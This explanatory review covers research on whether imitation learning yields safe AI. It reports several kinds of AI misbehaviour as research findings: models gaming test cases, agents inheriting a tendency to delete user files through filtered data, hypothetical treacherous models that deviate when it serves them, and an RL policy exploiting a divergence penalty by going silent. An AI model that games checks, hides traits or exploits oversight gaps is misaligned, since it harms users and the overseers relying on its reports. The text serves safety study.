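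The best evidence for ambiguity comes from Kutasov and colleagues' near-test transcripts. Misconduct fell to 15 per cent with transcripts that gave no reasons and to 3 per cent with transcripts that did. Both sets covered the same kind of situation, and the assistant declined every time, so too little variety can't explain the difference. The added instructions may have changed something else that does, such as how the assistant handled the rest of its task, but the cheese experiment also supports ambiguity as the explanation, and its demonstrations were identical.

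Variety seems to matter more when the new situation is very different. The large near-test set included reasons and cut misconduct in the tests to about 1 per cent, but near-test training did not improve results on the held-out audits. The advice transcripts did, with far less text. They differed from the near-test set in both topic and format, so it isn't clear which difference helped. In the linear experiment, training on 64,000 tasks still left a 12.7 per cent error, which suggests that variety alone may not be enough. But a network that learns matrices can't benefit from an explanation in words, so this result may have little bearing on language models.

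The evidence favours ambiguity as the reason demonstrations of correct decisions can achieve so little even in situations close to those in training. For distant situations, the two explanations are still hard to tell apart because no experiment has varied them separately. The written reasoning also has to be good, since it can pass on bad tendencies too.

The customer-records benchmark would suit such an experiment. One group of learners would train on 24 kinds of task and another on several hundred, with the same total number of runs. Half of each group would see a short explanation before every warning, and the other half would see an irrelevant remark of the same length. A third group would train on 24 kinds of task without explanations, but with pairs of runs that differ only in whether a value is valid. Each learner would then complete new kinds of task alone, and the benchmark's programs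 would count violations of the seven rules.

If too little variety is the problem, violations should fall as the number of kinds of task rises, and explanations should add little. If ambiguity is the problem, explanations and contrasting pairs should help even with 24 kinds of task, while adding several hundred kinds that fit the same wrong rule should not. The experiment would need about 200 independent runs per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 20 to 10 per cent. Runs of the same kind of task tend to succeed or fail together, so the developer should spread the runs over many more than six new kinds.

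## Can transcripts with no visible misconduct pass on unsafe tendencies?

Transcripts may contain no misconduct because the demonstrator is safe, or because a developer deleted the runs in which an unsafe demonstrator did harm. The transcripts can look the same in both cases, but only the safe demonstrator's policy is worth copying.

Suppose a demonstrator deletes every folder named "old" without looking inside, and in 5 jobs out of 100 that folder holds a needed file. The developer removes those five runs. The other 95 show a finished job and no damage, but they still show the demonstrator deleting "old" folders without checking them. A policy that copies these runs perfectly will do the same, and it will destroy a needed file in 5 per cent of new jobs.

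A stricter filter could remove every unchecked deletion as well. But unsafe tendencies can sometimes survive even when the remaining transcripts contain nothing suspicious.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They kept only answers in a strict numerical format, so no words remained. They then fine-tuned the original model on these answers, without the instruction about owls, and its preference for owls became much stronger. They call this subliminal learning, in which a learner acquires a demonstrator's trait from data that has no apparent connection with it.

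The same procedure passed on harmful behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with written reasoning about mathematics problems. A misaligned demonstrator produced the reasoning, and the learner became misaligned even though the researchers kept only correct and harmless examples. The researchers found no signs of the hidden traits when they read many examples themselves, and language models couldn't reliably detect them either.

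The effect seemed to require a shared starting model. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed a learner that started as GPT-4.1 nano, but not one that started as Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because both came from the same earlier version. When the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, Nature Asia reported that the researchers considered the mechanism unclear and thought traits such as favourite animals were simplistic.

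### Why one small step can change other behaviour

The shared start matters because the same weights affect many behaviours. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and g the gradient of a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The demonstrator acquires the trait by moving a small step to θ₀ − αg. This also changes its outputs on unrelated inputs by about −αJg, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to each weight. The learner then takes a small step to bring its unrelated outputs closer to the demonstrator's. With a squared-error loss, the step and its effect on the trait loss are

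$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\alpha\, J^{\top}Jg, \qquad g\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\alpha\,\|Jg\|^2 \le 0.$$

To a first approximation, the trait loss therefore can't rise, whatever the unrelated outputs are. Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the result for a network whose trained and unrelated outputs share every layer except the last. The argument doesn't depend on the trait being harmful, so a careful demonstrator might pass on care in the same way.

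A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows why the learner's starting point matters. The model's tendency to delete files is a + b, and its preference for low numbers is a − 0.5b. The demonstrator and learner both start with a = b = 0. Training raises both of the demonstrator's weights to 0.1, so its tendency to delete files becomes 0.2 and its number preference becomes 0.05. The learner is then trained only to match that number preference. Gradient descent moves its weights to a = 0.04 and b = −0.02, which raises its tendency to delete files from 0 to 0.02. If the learner instead starts with a = 0.3 and b = −0.3, its tendency to delete files is still 0 at first, but matching the same number preference moves its weights to a = −0.02 and b = −0.14, which lowers that tendency to −0.16.

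The proof covers only one training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over a whole training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits through ten of its outputs and left three extra outputs untrained. They then trained a second network, with the same starting weights, to match only the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The second network recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

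The learner's updates pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition in 78 per cent of steps. The agreement was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the learner matched the extra outputs as well as before. They needed labelled digits to measure the trait, so a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for couldn't do the same.

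### Where the effect was weak or absent

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and confirmed the main result. In the most striking case, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a demonstrator told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers. The figure was 0.06 per cent after training on numbers from a model without that instruction. Gemma showed a weaker effect and Ministral almost none. Even in Qwen, preferences for elephants, dogs and tigers fell when they should have risen. Chess moves generally transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did.

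Transfer also depends on the training method and the prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer in their models depended on the size of the added weights in low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for wolves reached 50 per cent when they tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13 per cent without a system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

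However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer after training all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also found that transfer doesn't strictly require a shared start. For each pair of Pythia models, they counted how often a learner's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control learner.

| Shared by demonstrator and learner | Learners above every control | Median increase among them |
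|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four shares were well above chance. But the typical effect between models with different starting weights was small, and the medians exclude learners that did not exceed the controls. Choosing a demonstrator from another model family should therefore reduce the risk without removing it.

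Researchers still disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain the transfer as an accumulation of small biases. For each answer r, they compare its probability with and without the demonstrator's biased instruction. In a version with one neutral prompt, the gap is

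$$G(r) = \log P(r\mid\text{biased prompt}) - \log P(r\mid\text{neutral prompt}).$$

A single list of numbers can have a positive or negative gap, but the average gap over the demonstrator's own answers is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative. Each answer with a positive gap tends to push the learner slightly towards acting as if it had received the biased instruction. The gap predicted the effect of a single update poorly, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27, but over 200 updates, groups of answers with larger gaps produced more drift, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85.

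Penalising drift in the direction of the trait, as this account suggests, reduced malicious responses from 29.6 to 6.5 per cent in one experiment, but the developer has to know which trait to measure. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues (2026) also attribute transfer to a single direction in the model's internal activity. They suggest that transfer fails between different models because the same direction affects unrelated outputs differently in each.

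### Agents that inherit a readiness to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a tendency that could destroy a user's files. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer, until it deleted too readily. This demonstrator then wrote 400 plans for tasks that never called for deletion, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "clean", then fine-tuned the original Llama model on the rest.

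They tested the learner on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder action. In a second test, the learner could investigate for several turns, and its commands changed a simulated system. To separate a readiness to delete from other effects of training, they also trained learners on plans from two harmless demonstrators. One had learned random tasks, and the other had learned the deletion tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion.

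| Agent | Destructive first action, one turn | Destructive first action, several turns | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Copied random-task demonstrator | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Copied reversible-action demonstrator | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Copied deleting demonstrator | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the increase in the one-turn test came from the demonstrators' planning style rather than from a tendency to delete. The demonstrators wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and learners that copied this style sometimes chose a destructive action. When learners could investigate first, the effect almost disappeared for the two controls, but the learner trained on the deleting demonstrator still chose a destructive action first in a quarter of trials.

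The size of the effect is uncertain because it varied greatly between training runs. Three identically trained learners chose destruction first in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent of one-turn trials. With 500 trials per learner, each rate is fairly precise, but three learners are too few to estimate the average reliably. A related test with real shell commands found the unwanted behaviour in only 2 of 26 tasks, which could be chance. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, learners obeyed in at least 97 per cent of trials in nearly every test.

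As a second filter, Dang and colleagues asked another language model to flag any plan that even hinted at disposal. It flagged one in 1,200, and the average rate of destructive first actions did not fall after they removed that plan.

The filter may even have helped to transmit the trait. It removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the deleting demonstrator's plans, including all of its plans for some tasks. The set of remaining tasks could therefore carry information about the demonstrator, even if every remaining plan was harmless. But the trait also transferred in larger Qwen models, where the filter kept most plans, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation. The visible actions don't explain the transfer either. The surviving plans contained less consequential actions than the reversible-action demonstrator's plans, so copying them should have made the learner more cautious.

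*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of demonstrators and learners and found that the traits generally weakened or held steady with repeated copying. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing also got worse.

### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

In an August 2025 experiment, researchers removed every bad result but kept the reasoning that preceded the good ones. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which the researchers counted as gaming the tests. The model gamed the tests in 28 per cent of its answers when its instructions encouraged it to pass at any cost.

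The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem under these instructions, removed every gamed answer and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest solutions. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instructions, the model gamed new problems of the same kind more often than before. When they kept the instructions in the training data, gaming fell.

The solutions were honest, but the model's written reasoning often focused on the tests. The model mentioned test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case for this test, then wrote a correct program. In Anthropic's experiments, good reasons in the transcripts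 reduced misconduct. Here, the reasoning about tests may have increased it.

Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed the tests before training. In every model, training without the instructions led to more gaming than training with them. The researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, because it also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the solutions.

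Some readers objected that the result was unsurprising if the reasoning was so suspicious. The researchers replied that of ten randomly sampled solutions, two were clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. One reader suspected that the filter had favoured problems that were hard to game, leaving examples in which the model talked about gaming but couldn't do it. The researchers answered that because the model made ten attempts at each problem, they could often keep an honest solution even to problems it usually gamed.

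Another reader doubted that the filter had caught every gamed solution. The researchers had found and removed two or three that their automatic judge missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. But they agreed with readers that they should train a model on the programs without the reasoning. That would help show whether the increase comes from the readable reasoning or from some hidden pattern in the programs. Until someone runs that test, the safest lesson is that a filter should check the reasoning as well as the result.

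### A safe driver with a misleading record

Transcripts can also mislead when the demonstrator is safe and nobody has filtered anything. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera's view includes the dashboard, the learner may brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it.

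Suppose a driver makes 6,000 decisions in ten minutes and brakes 20 times, for three seconds each. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light is already on differs from her only when she starts or stops braking, so it makes 40 errors and is 99.3 per cent accurate on the recording. Another policy brakes for pedestrians but starts and stops two decisions late, so it makes 80 errors and is 98.7 per cent accurate. On the road, the second policy brakes a fifth of a second late, but the first never brakes, because the brake light comes on only after the car starts braking.

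De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by adding the previous action to the learner's input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. The learners reached almost zero error on held-out recordings, but some needed many more demonstrations to perform well in use, and others never did. They also cite a driving simulation in which access to the car's past positions improved the score on held-out data but raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the common case in which a learner repeats the demonstrator's last action.

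The driver's recordings do contain evidence against the brake-light policy, because she started braking 20 times while the light was off. To make better use of such evidence, de Haan and colleagues train policies that rely on different inputs and ask the demonstrator what to do in states where the policies choose different actions. If the demonstrator isn't available, they run the policies and compare their rewards. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead vary the starting state to identify misleading inputs and hide them from the learner.

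### When the demonstrator knows something the learner can't see

More recordings can't solve the problem if they never show what caused the demonstrator's action, as with the engineer who knew which backup folders were the only copies. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can make the problem worse by treating its own guesses as evidence about what the demonstrator knew.

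Suppose a driver checks the forecast before each trip, and the road is icy on one trip in five. She drives slowly on ice and fast otherwise. The recordings don't include the forecast, so a perfect copy of her visible behaviour starts fast on 80 per cent of trips, whether or not the road is icy. It therefore drives fast on ice in 16 per cent of all trips (0.2 × 0.8), which she never does.

Now suppose the road ahead glistens, which happens on 90 per cent of icy roads and 10 per cent of others. In the recordings, whenever the driver was going fast and the road glistened, it was merely wet, and she kept her speed. The copy does the same, as if its own speed proved that there was no ice. But it chose that speed without knowing the forecast, so the correct probability of ice is

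$$P(\text{ice}\mid \text{do(fast)}, \text{glistening}) = \frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8\times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

The term "do(fast)" means that the policy itself chose to drive fast, so the choice carries no information about the road. A learner that used this probability would slow down 69 per cent of the time when it saw the road glisten. In every 100 trips, it would slow down on about 10 of the 16 dangerous ones, but it would start all 16 too fast.

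The guarantees for discrete actions don't apply here because they require the environment to respond to each action as it did in the recordings, where driving fast never led to a skid on ice. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion and show that a language model can make it by treating its own earlier statements as facts from someone better informed.

The remedy Ortega and colleagues propose resembles DAgger, with a demonstrator who knows the hidden information. If the driver said "slow down" during some of the learner's fast trips, the learner would discover that its own speed isn't evidence of a dry road. They argue that recordings alone, however many, generally can't provide this correction without assumptions about what is hidden. The problem is small when the learner's observations reveal the hidden information.

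*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* points out a related danger for language agents. A knowledgeable demonstrator rarely needs to ask questions, so a model trained to imitate her rarely asks them either. When it lacks facts that she had, it guesses and acts as confidently as she did, giving the user no sign that anything was missing.

Giving the demonstrator less information can help. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied a program that demonstrates driving in a simulator. The program had access to the exact speed of every vehicle and could react to pedestrians hidden from the learner's cameras. The researchers restricted it to road users the cameras could see, and made it slow down at night and in heavy rain. The program drove as well as before, and the learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones. The score combines progress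 with penalties for collisions and other infractions, so it doesn't measure safety alone.

### What curation can establish

Careful curation can establish what the transcripts contain. If a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misconduct, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about one in 1,000 contains misconduct she would recognise. This finding puts no upper bound on how often the learner will misbehave on other tasks, or on the same tasks when it lacks information the demonstrator had.

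A high rejection rate is also evidence that the demonstrator is unsafe. In the first set of experiments by Dang and colleagues, the filter removed at least 39 per cent of the deleting demonstrator's plans but no more than 3 of 400 from either control demonstrator. A developer who kept only the filtered data set would lose this warning. But a low rejection rate doesn't prove that the demonstrator is safe, because its tasks may never have given it a reason to misbehave.

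Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing both the demonstrator and the learner on ambiguous tasks. Their results also suggest testing several learners from separate training runs, since one may delete in 9 per cent of trials and another in 60 per cent. To check for hidden information, a developer can have the demonstrator repeat the task with only what the learner will see. If she then makes dangerous mistakes, her safety depended on something the transcripts leave out.

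## Can an imitator stay safe by asking for help when it is uncertain?

Before an engineer deletes a folder to free disk space, she thinks about what would happen if it disappeared. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that this kind of planning makes people risky to copy. A flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn to predict human decisions by approximating the process that produces them, including the planning. The approximation won't be exact, so the learner may end up with a planner that competently pursues slightly wrong goals. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the learner infers planning without that limit.

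Krueger was unsure how much this matters. Small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless, and developers could restrict the learner to models that can't plan. One reader replied that the data would rule out a dangerous planner, because a very capable planner would have sought power for almost any goal and the recorded person never did. Krueger thought this was a very good argument but doubted that neural networks learn by eliminating hypotheses. A network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period during training.

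Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a learner has to explain all its data, and that "people act like people in most situations but plan optimally in a few" would be a cumbersome explanation. They think even very thorough human work is easy to tell apart from optimal planning. They also point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor copy.

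A reader objected that people have lacked the ability to take control, so their record doesn't show what they would do if they had it. Hahm and colleagues' web agents also looked safe partly because they lacked the skill to complete harmful tasks. The reader still expected imitation to be safe, but only because he doubted it would produce very powerful systems.

### Acting only where the models agree

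This debate is about which model a learner will probably find. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, avoid the question by having the imitator keep many models of the demonstrator at once. It learns while it acts, in an environment that never restarts:

1. The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies and gives each policy π a weight w(π). The weights add up to 1.
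2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the policy gave to her action, then rescales the weights. Its own actions don't change them, so it doesn't treat its guesses as evidence about her.
3. It ranks the policies by weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
4. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives to it.
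5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If K is the set of kept policies and h is everything that has happened so far, the probability of taking action a alone and the probability θ of asking are

$$\hat\pi(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in K}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid h).$$

Suppose two policies remain and there are two possible actions:

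| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second policy | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Imitator acts alone | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The imitator takes A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3. If the policies had equal weights and the demonstrator answers with B, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8.

As long as K contains the demonstrator's true policy π*, the probability that the imitator picks an action without asking for help is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would pick it. So if she would never take an action, the imitator won't take it on its own either.

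### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in K throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w(π*), where w(π*) is the true policy's starting weight. So if the demonstrator never commits a violation, the imitator commits one with probability at most α/w(π*), however long it runs. This bound doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, because the imitator asks for whatever information it lacks.

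If the demonstrator does sometimes commit violations, asking can make them slightly more common. Suppose the first policy in the table is the true one. Action B then occurs with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, because the imitator may choose it alone or she may choose it when asked. In general, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as if she were in control. If the values of θ never add up to more than S over a run, any event is at most e^S times as likely. (This calculation is not in the paper.) For S = 2, an event with a one in a million chance under the demonstrator has at most a 7.4 in a million chance under the imitator.

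The paper limits the requests for help, where |A| is the number of possible actions:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^*)}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, requests must become rare, though they may never stop. Another theorem shows that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but its upper limit on the imitator's probability is extremely loose. With two actions, w(π*) = 0.5, α = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, that limit is below 1 only for events with a probability below about 10^−4,300 under the demonstrator.

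The method did far better in a small simulation than the theorem guarantees. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million policies, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight called for a recommendation, and it asked for help on roughly 4 per cent of those. The theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ here is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

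The simulation met the most important assumption, that the list of candidates includes the true policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any computer model of a real demonstrator will differ from her somewhat. A developer also has to set α well below w(π*) without knowing its value. Updating every candidate's weight is impractical for a realistic list, such as all programs that run within some time limit.

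The demonstrator must also be available whenever the imitator asks for help. A vehicle that made ten decisions a second and asked for help with 1 per cent of them would need 60 answers in a ten-minute drive, each within a tenth of a second.

The theorems about events also require an action to have the same effect no matter who chooses it. The engineer breaks this condition because she knows which backup folders hold the only copy and the imitator doesn't. After enough jobs, every plausible model would predict the same deletion rate for her, so the imitator would almost stop asking for help. It would still destroy needed files as often as a perfect copy of her visible behaviour would.

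### How much does this solve?

The researchers announced the result in a 2021 post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment concerns the goals of the model that training selects. The researchers had in mind a treacherous model, which has a goal of its own and predicts the demonstrator well until a wrong prediction would serve that goal. If the true policy is in K, its prediction will differ from the treacherous model's at that moment, and the imitator will ask for help instead of following the treacherous model.

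Readers questioned how many requests this would take. Suppose there are N candidate policies and each wrong one misbehaves at a different time. Each request then eliminates only one wrong policy, so the imitator may have to ask about N times. One reader thought that describing the true policy might take 100 bits more than describing a treacherous one. There could then be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous policies, far too many to eliminate one at a time.

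Cohen answered that ordinary observations would quickly remove most wrong policies. He also guessed that a treacherous policy is usually more complicated than the true one, since it has to compute the true prediction and then determine when to depart from it. The reader disagreed, because a short program might generate the true policy as one step of its computation, just as a compressed file can be smaller than the original.

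Another reader sketched a rule for two actions and a deterministic demonstrator. Suppose that all treacherous policies together have a starting weight of at most ε, and that the true policy has at least δ. The imitator discards candidates with a weight below δ and removes others when they make a wrong prediction. It acts alone only if one action has at least ε more weight behind it than the other, or if no remaining policy predicts the other. The number of requests is then roughly

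$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.00001, this is on the order of 100 requests for help, while eliminating policies of weight δ one at a time could take 100,000. The dispute is therefore about whether the ratio ε/δ is small for realistic learners, which nobody in the discussion could show.

Some readers saw a larger gap between this method and ordinary training, which produces a single neural network rather than a weighted list of policies. A developer could train several networks from different random starting points and have the system ask for help when they disagree. But networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right.

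Another objection was that an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers will have a strong incentive to use other methods if those produce more capable systems. Cohen agreed, and said the work was about safe prediction and that planning would have to come from elsewhere. One proposal is to imitate a person assisted by earlier imitators, then repeat the process with the new imitator. Cohen thought the guarantees would probably carry over from one round to the next, but that the possible error would grow each time.

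### Reinforcement learning on top of an imitator

Developers of language models already train the imitator further with reinforcement learning. To keep the new policy from doing anything too strange, they often penalise its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator, which is large when the new policy often does things the imitator rarely would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may constrain the policy very little in new situations.

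Suppose an engineer would never switch off a backup system, but the imitator is in a situation unlike any in its recordings. Because the imitator can't rule out switching the system off, it gives that action a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that always switches the system off in this situation then has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator at that step. If the limit on divergence for the whole run is 10, reinforcement learning can select this policy whenever it earns more reward. The policy's divergence from the engineer would be infinite, but the limit applies only to its divergence from the imitator.

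The paper proves a general version for an ideal imitator that considers every computable policy and favours short programs. For each model of the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both models fit all data from before the event equally well. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the second model has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. A policy that follows the second model therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it runs. Extra demonstrations help very slowly, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet.

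Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The learned policy played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The researchers limited the policy's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens.

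With the divergence limit at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With the limit at 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's conversations better in 85 per cent of comparisons with the limit at 10 and 89 per cent with the limit at 20.

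The policy used most of its allowed divergence in switching to silence, and staying silent then added almost none. With the same limit on total divergence, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty replies. A low average divergence per token can therefore be misleading. The experiment shows only that reinforcement learning can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out, not that a stronger system would find a catastrophic strategy.

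The paper's proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. This imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, provided that her true policy is in K. Any policy within a set divergence limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the demonstrator, and can't do anything she would never do. Sometimes no action will be acceptable, and the system will have to ask for help. The researchers couldn't test this remedy because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently.

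### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the weighted list with a measure of distance between situations. Let p(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and m(x) the action the demonstrator would take there. They assume that

$$\big|p(x,m(x))-p(x,m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

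An action that the demonstrator took in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one she would take now. The agent sees her action only when it asks for help, and it never observes p.

Even with this assumption, no method succeeds in every case. Suppose each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe action in any other section. If L = 1, the wrong action has an average chance of one in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. An agent that faces a million random situations and asks for help 1,000 times has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of the situations is only about one in 77,000, although the demonstrator always avoids it.

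A guarantee is possible if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. To keep mistakes rare, the agent gives weights to the policies in this set, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the demonstrator's answers, and chooses its action from a policy picked according to the weights. It asks for help at random from time to time. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the demonstrator took the action the agent is about to take.

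As the number of steps T grows, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. But the guarantee allows about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) requests, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of values used to describe each situation. Over a million steps, that is about a quarter of all steps when n is 2, and 72 per cent when n is 10.

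*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to tasks in which the agent must also earn reward and its actions can permanently change which states it can reach. It proves that the agent's average reward per step approaches the demonstrator's while requests for help become rare. Since an early crash can reduce the reward at every later step, the agent can't achieve this by crashing and then driving well. The earlier *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, but asks for help once it has entered one. This works if a person can undo the damage, such as by putting back an object that a robot has pushed off a table, but it is too late if the damage is permanent, as with a deleted file.

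The disk agent needs a suitable measure of distance between sessions, which is hard to find. If a session differed from an earlier one only by a folder name, the agent would treat it as familiar and delete the folder without asking. A useful measure would have to compare the sessions by what the deletion would destroy.

### Estimating uncertainty in practice

Supervised fine-tuning alone is unlikely to teach an agent when to ask for help, because a knowledgeable demonstrator rarely needs to ask. Practical systems therefore add a separate signal, such as disagreement among several networks or SafeDAgger's prediction of the learner's error. Cohen and colleagues describe a variant by Hoque and colleagues (2021) that starts asking when the predicted error rises above one threshold and stops only when the error falls below a lower one. The demonstrator answers more questions in total but is interrupted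 less often.

Disagreement is a weak signal when the networks make the same mistakes. Suppose five networks each choose a destructive command in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all five choose it in one case in ten billion. If half of each network's errors are shared by all five, they agree on the destructive command in at least 0.5 per cent of cases, and the agent doesn't ask for help in those cases. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such ensembles where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

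A developer should therefore test how many harmful actions the signal misses, in addition to how well it predicts ordinary errors. If an agent would destroy a needed file in 1 per cent of jobs, a signal that catches 90 per cent of these cases still leaves one loss in 1,000 jobs. Reducing losses to one in a million jobs requires a signal that misses at most one case in 10,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is that low, the developer would need about 30,000 independent cases in which the agent was about to do harm, and the signal would have to catch every one.
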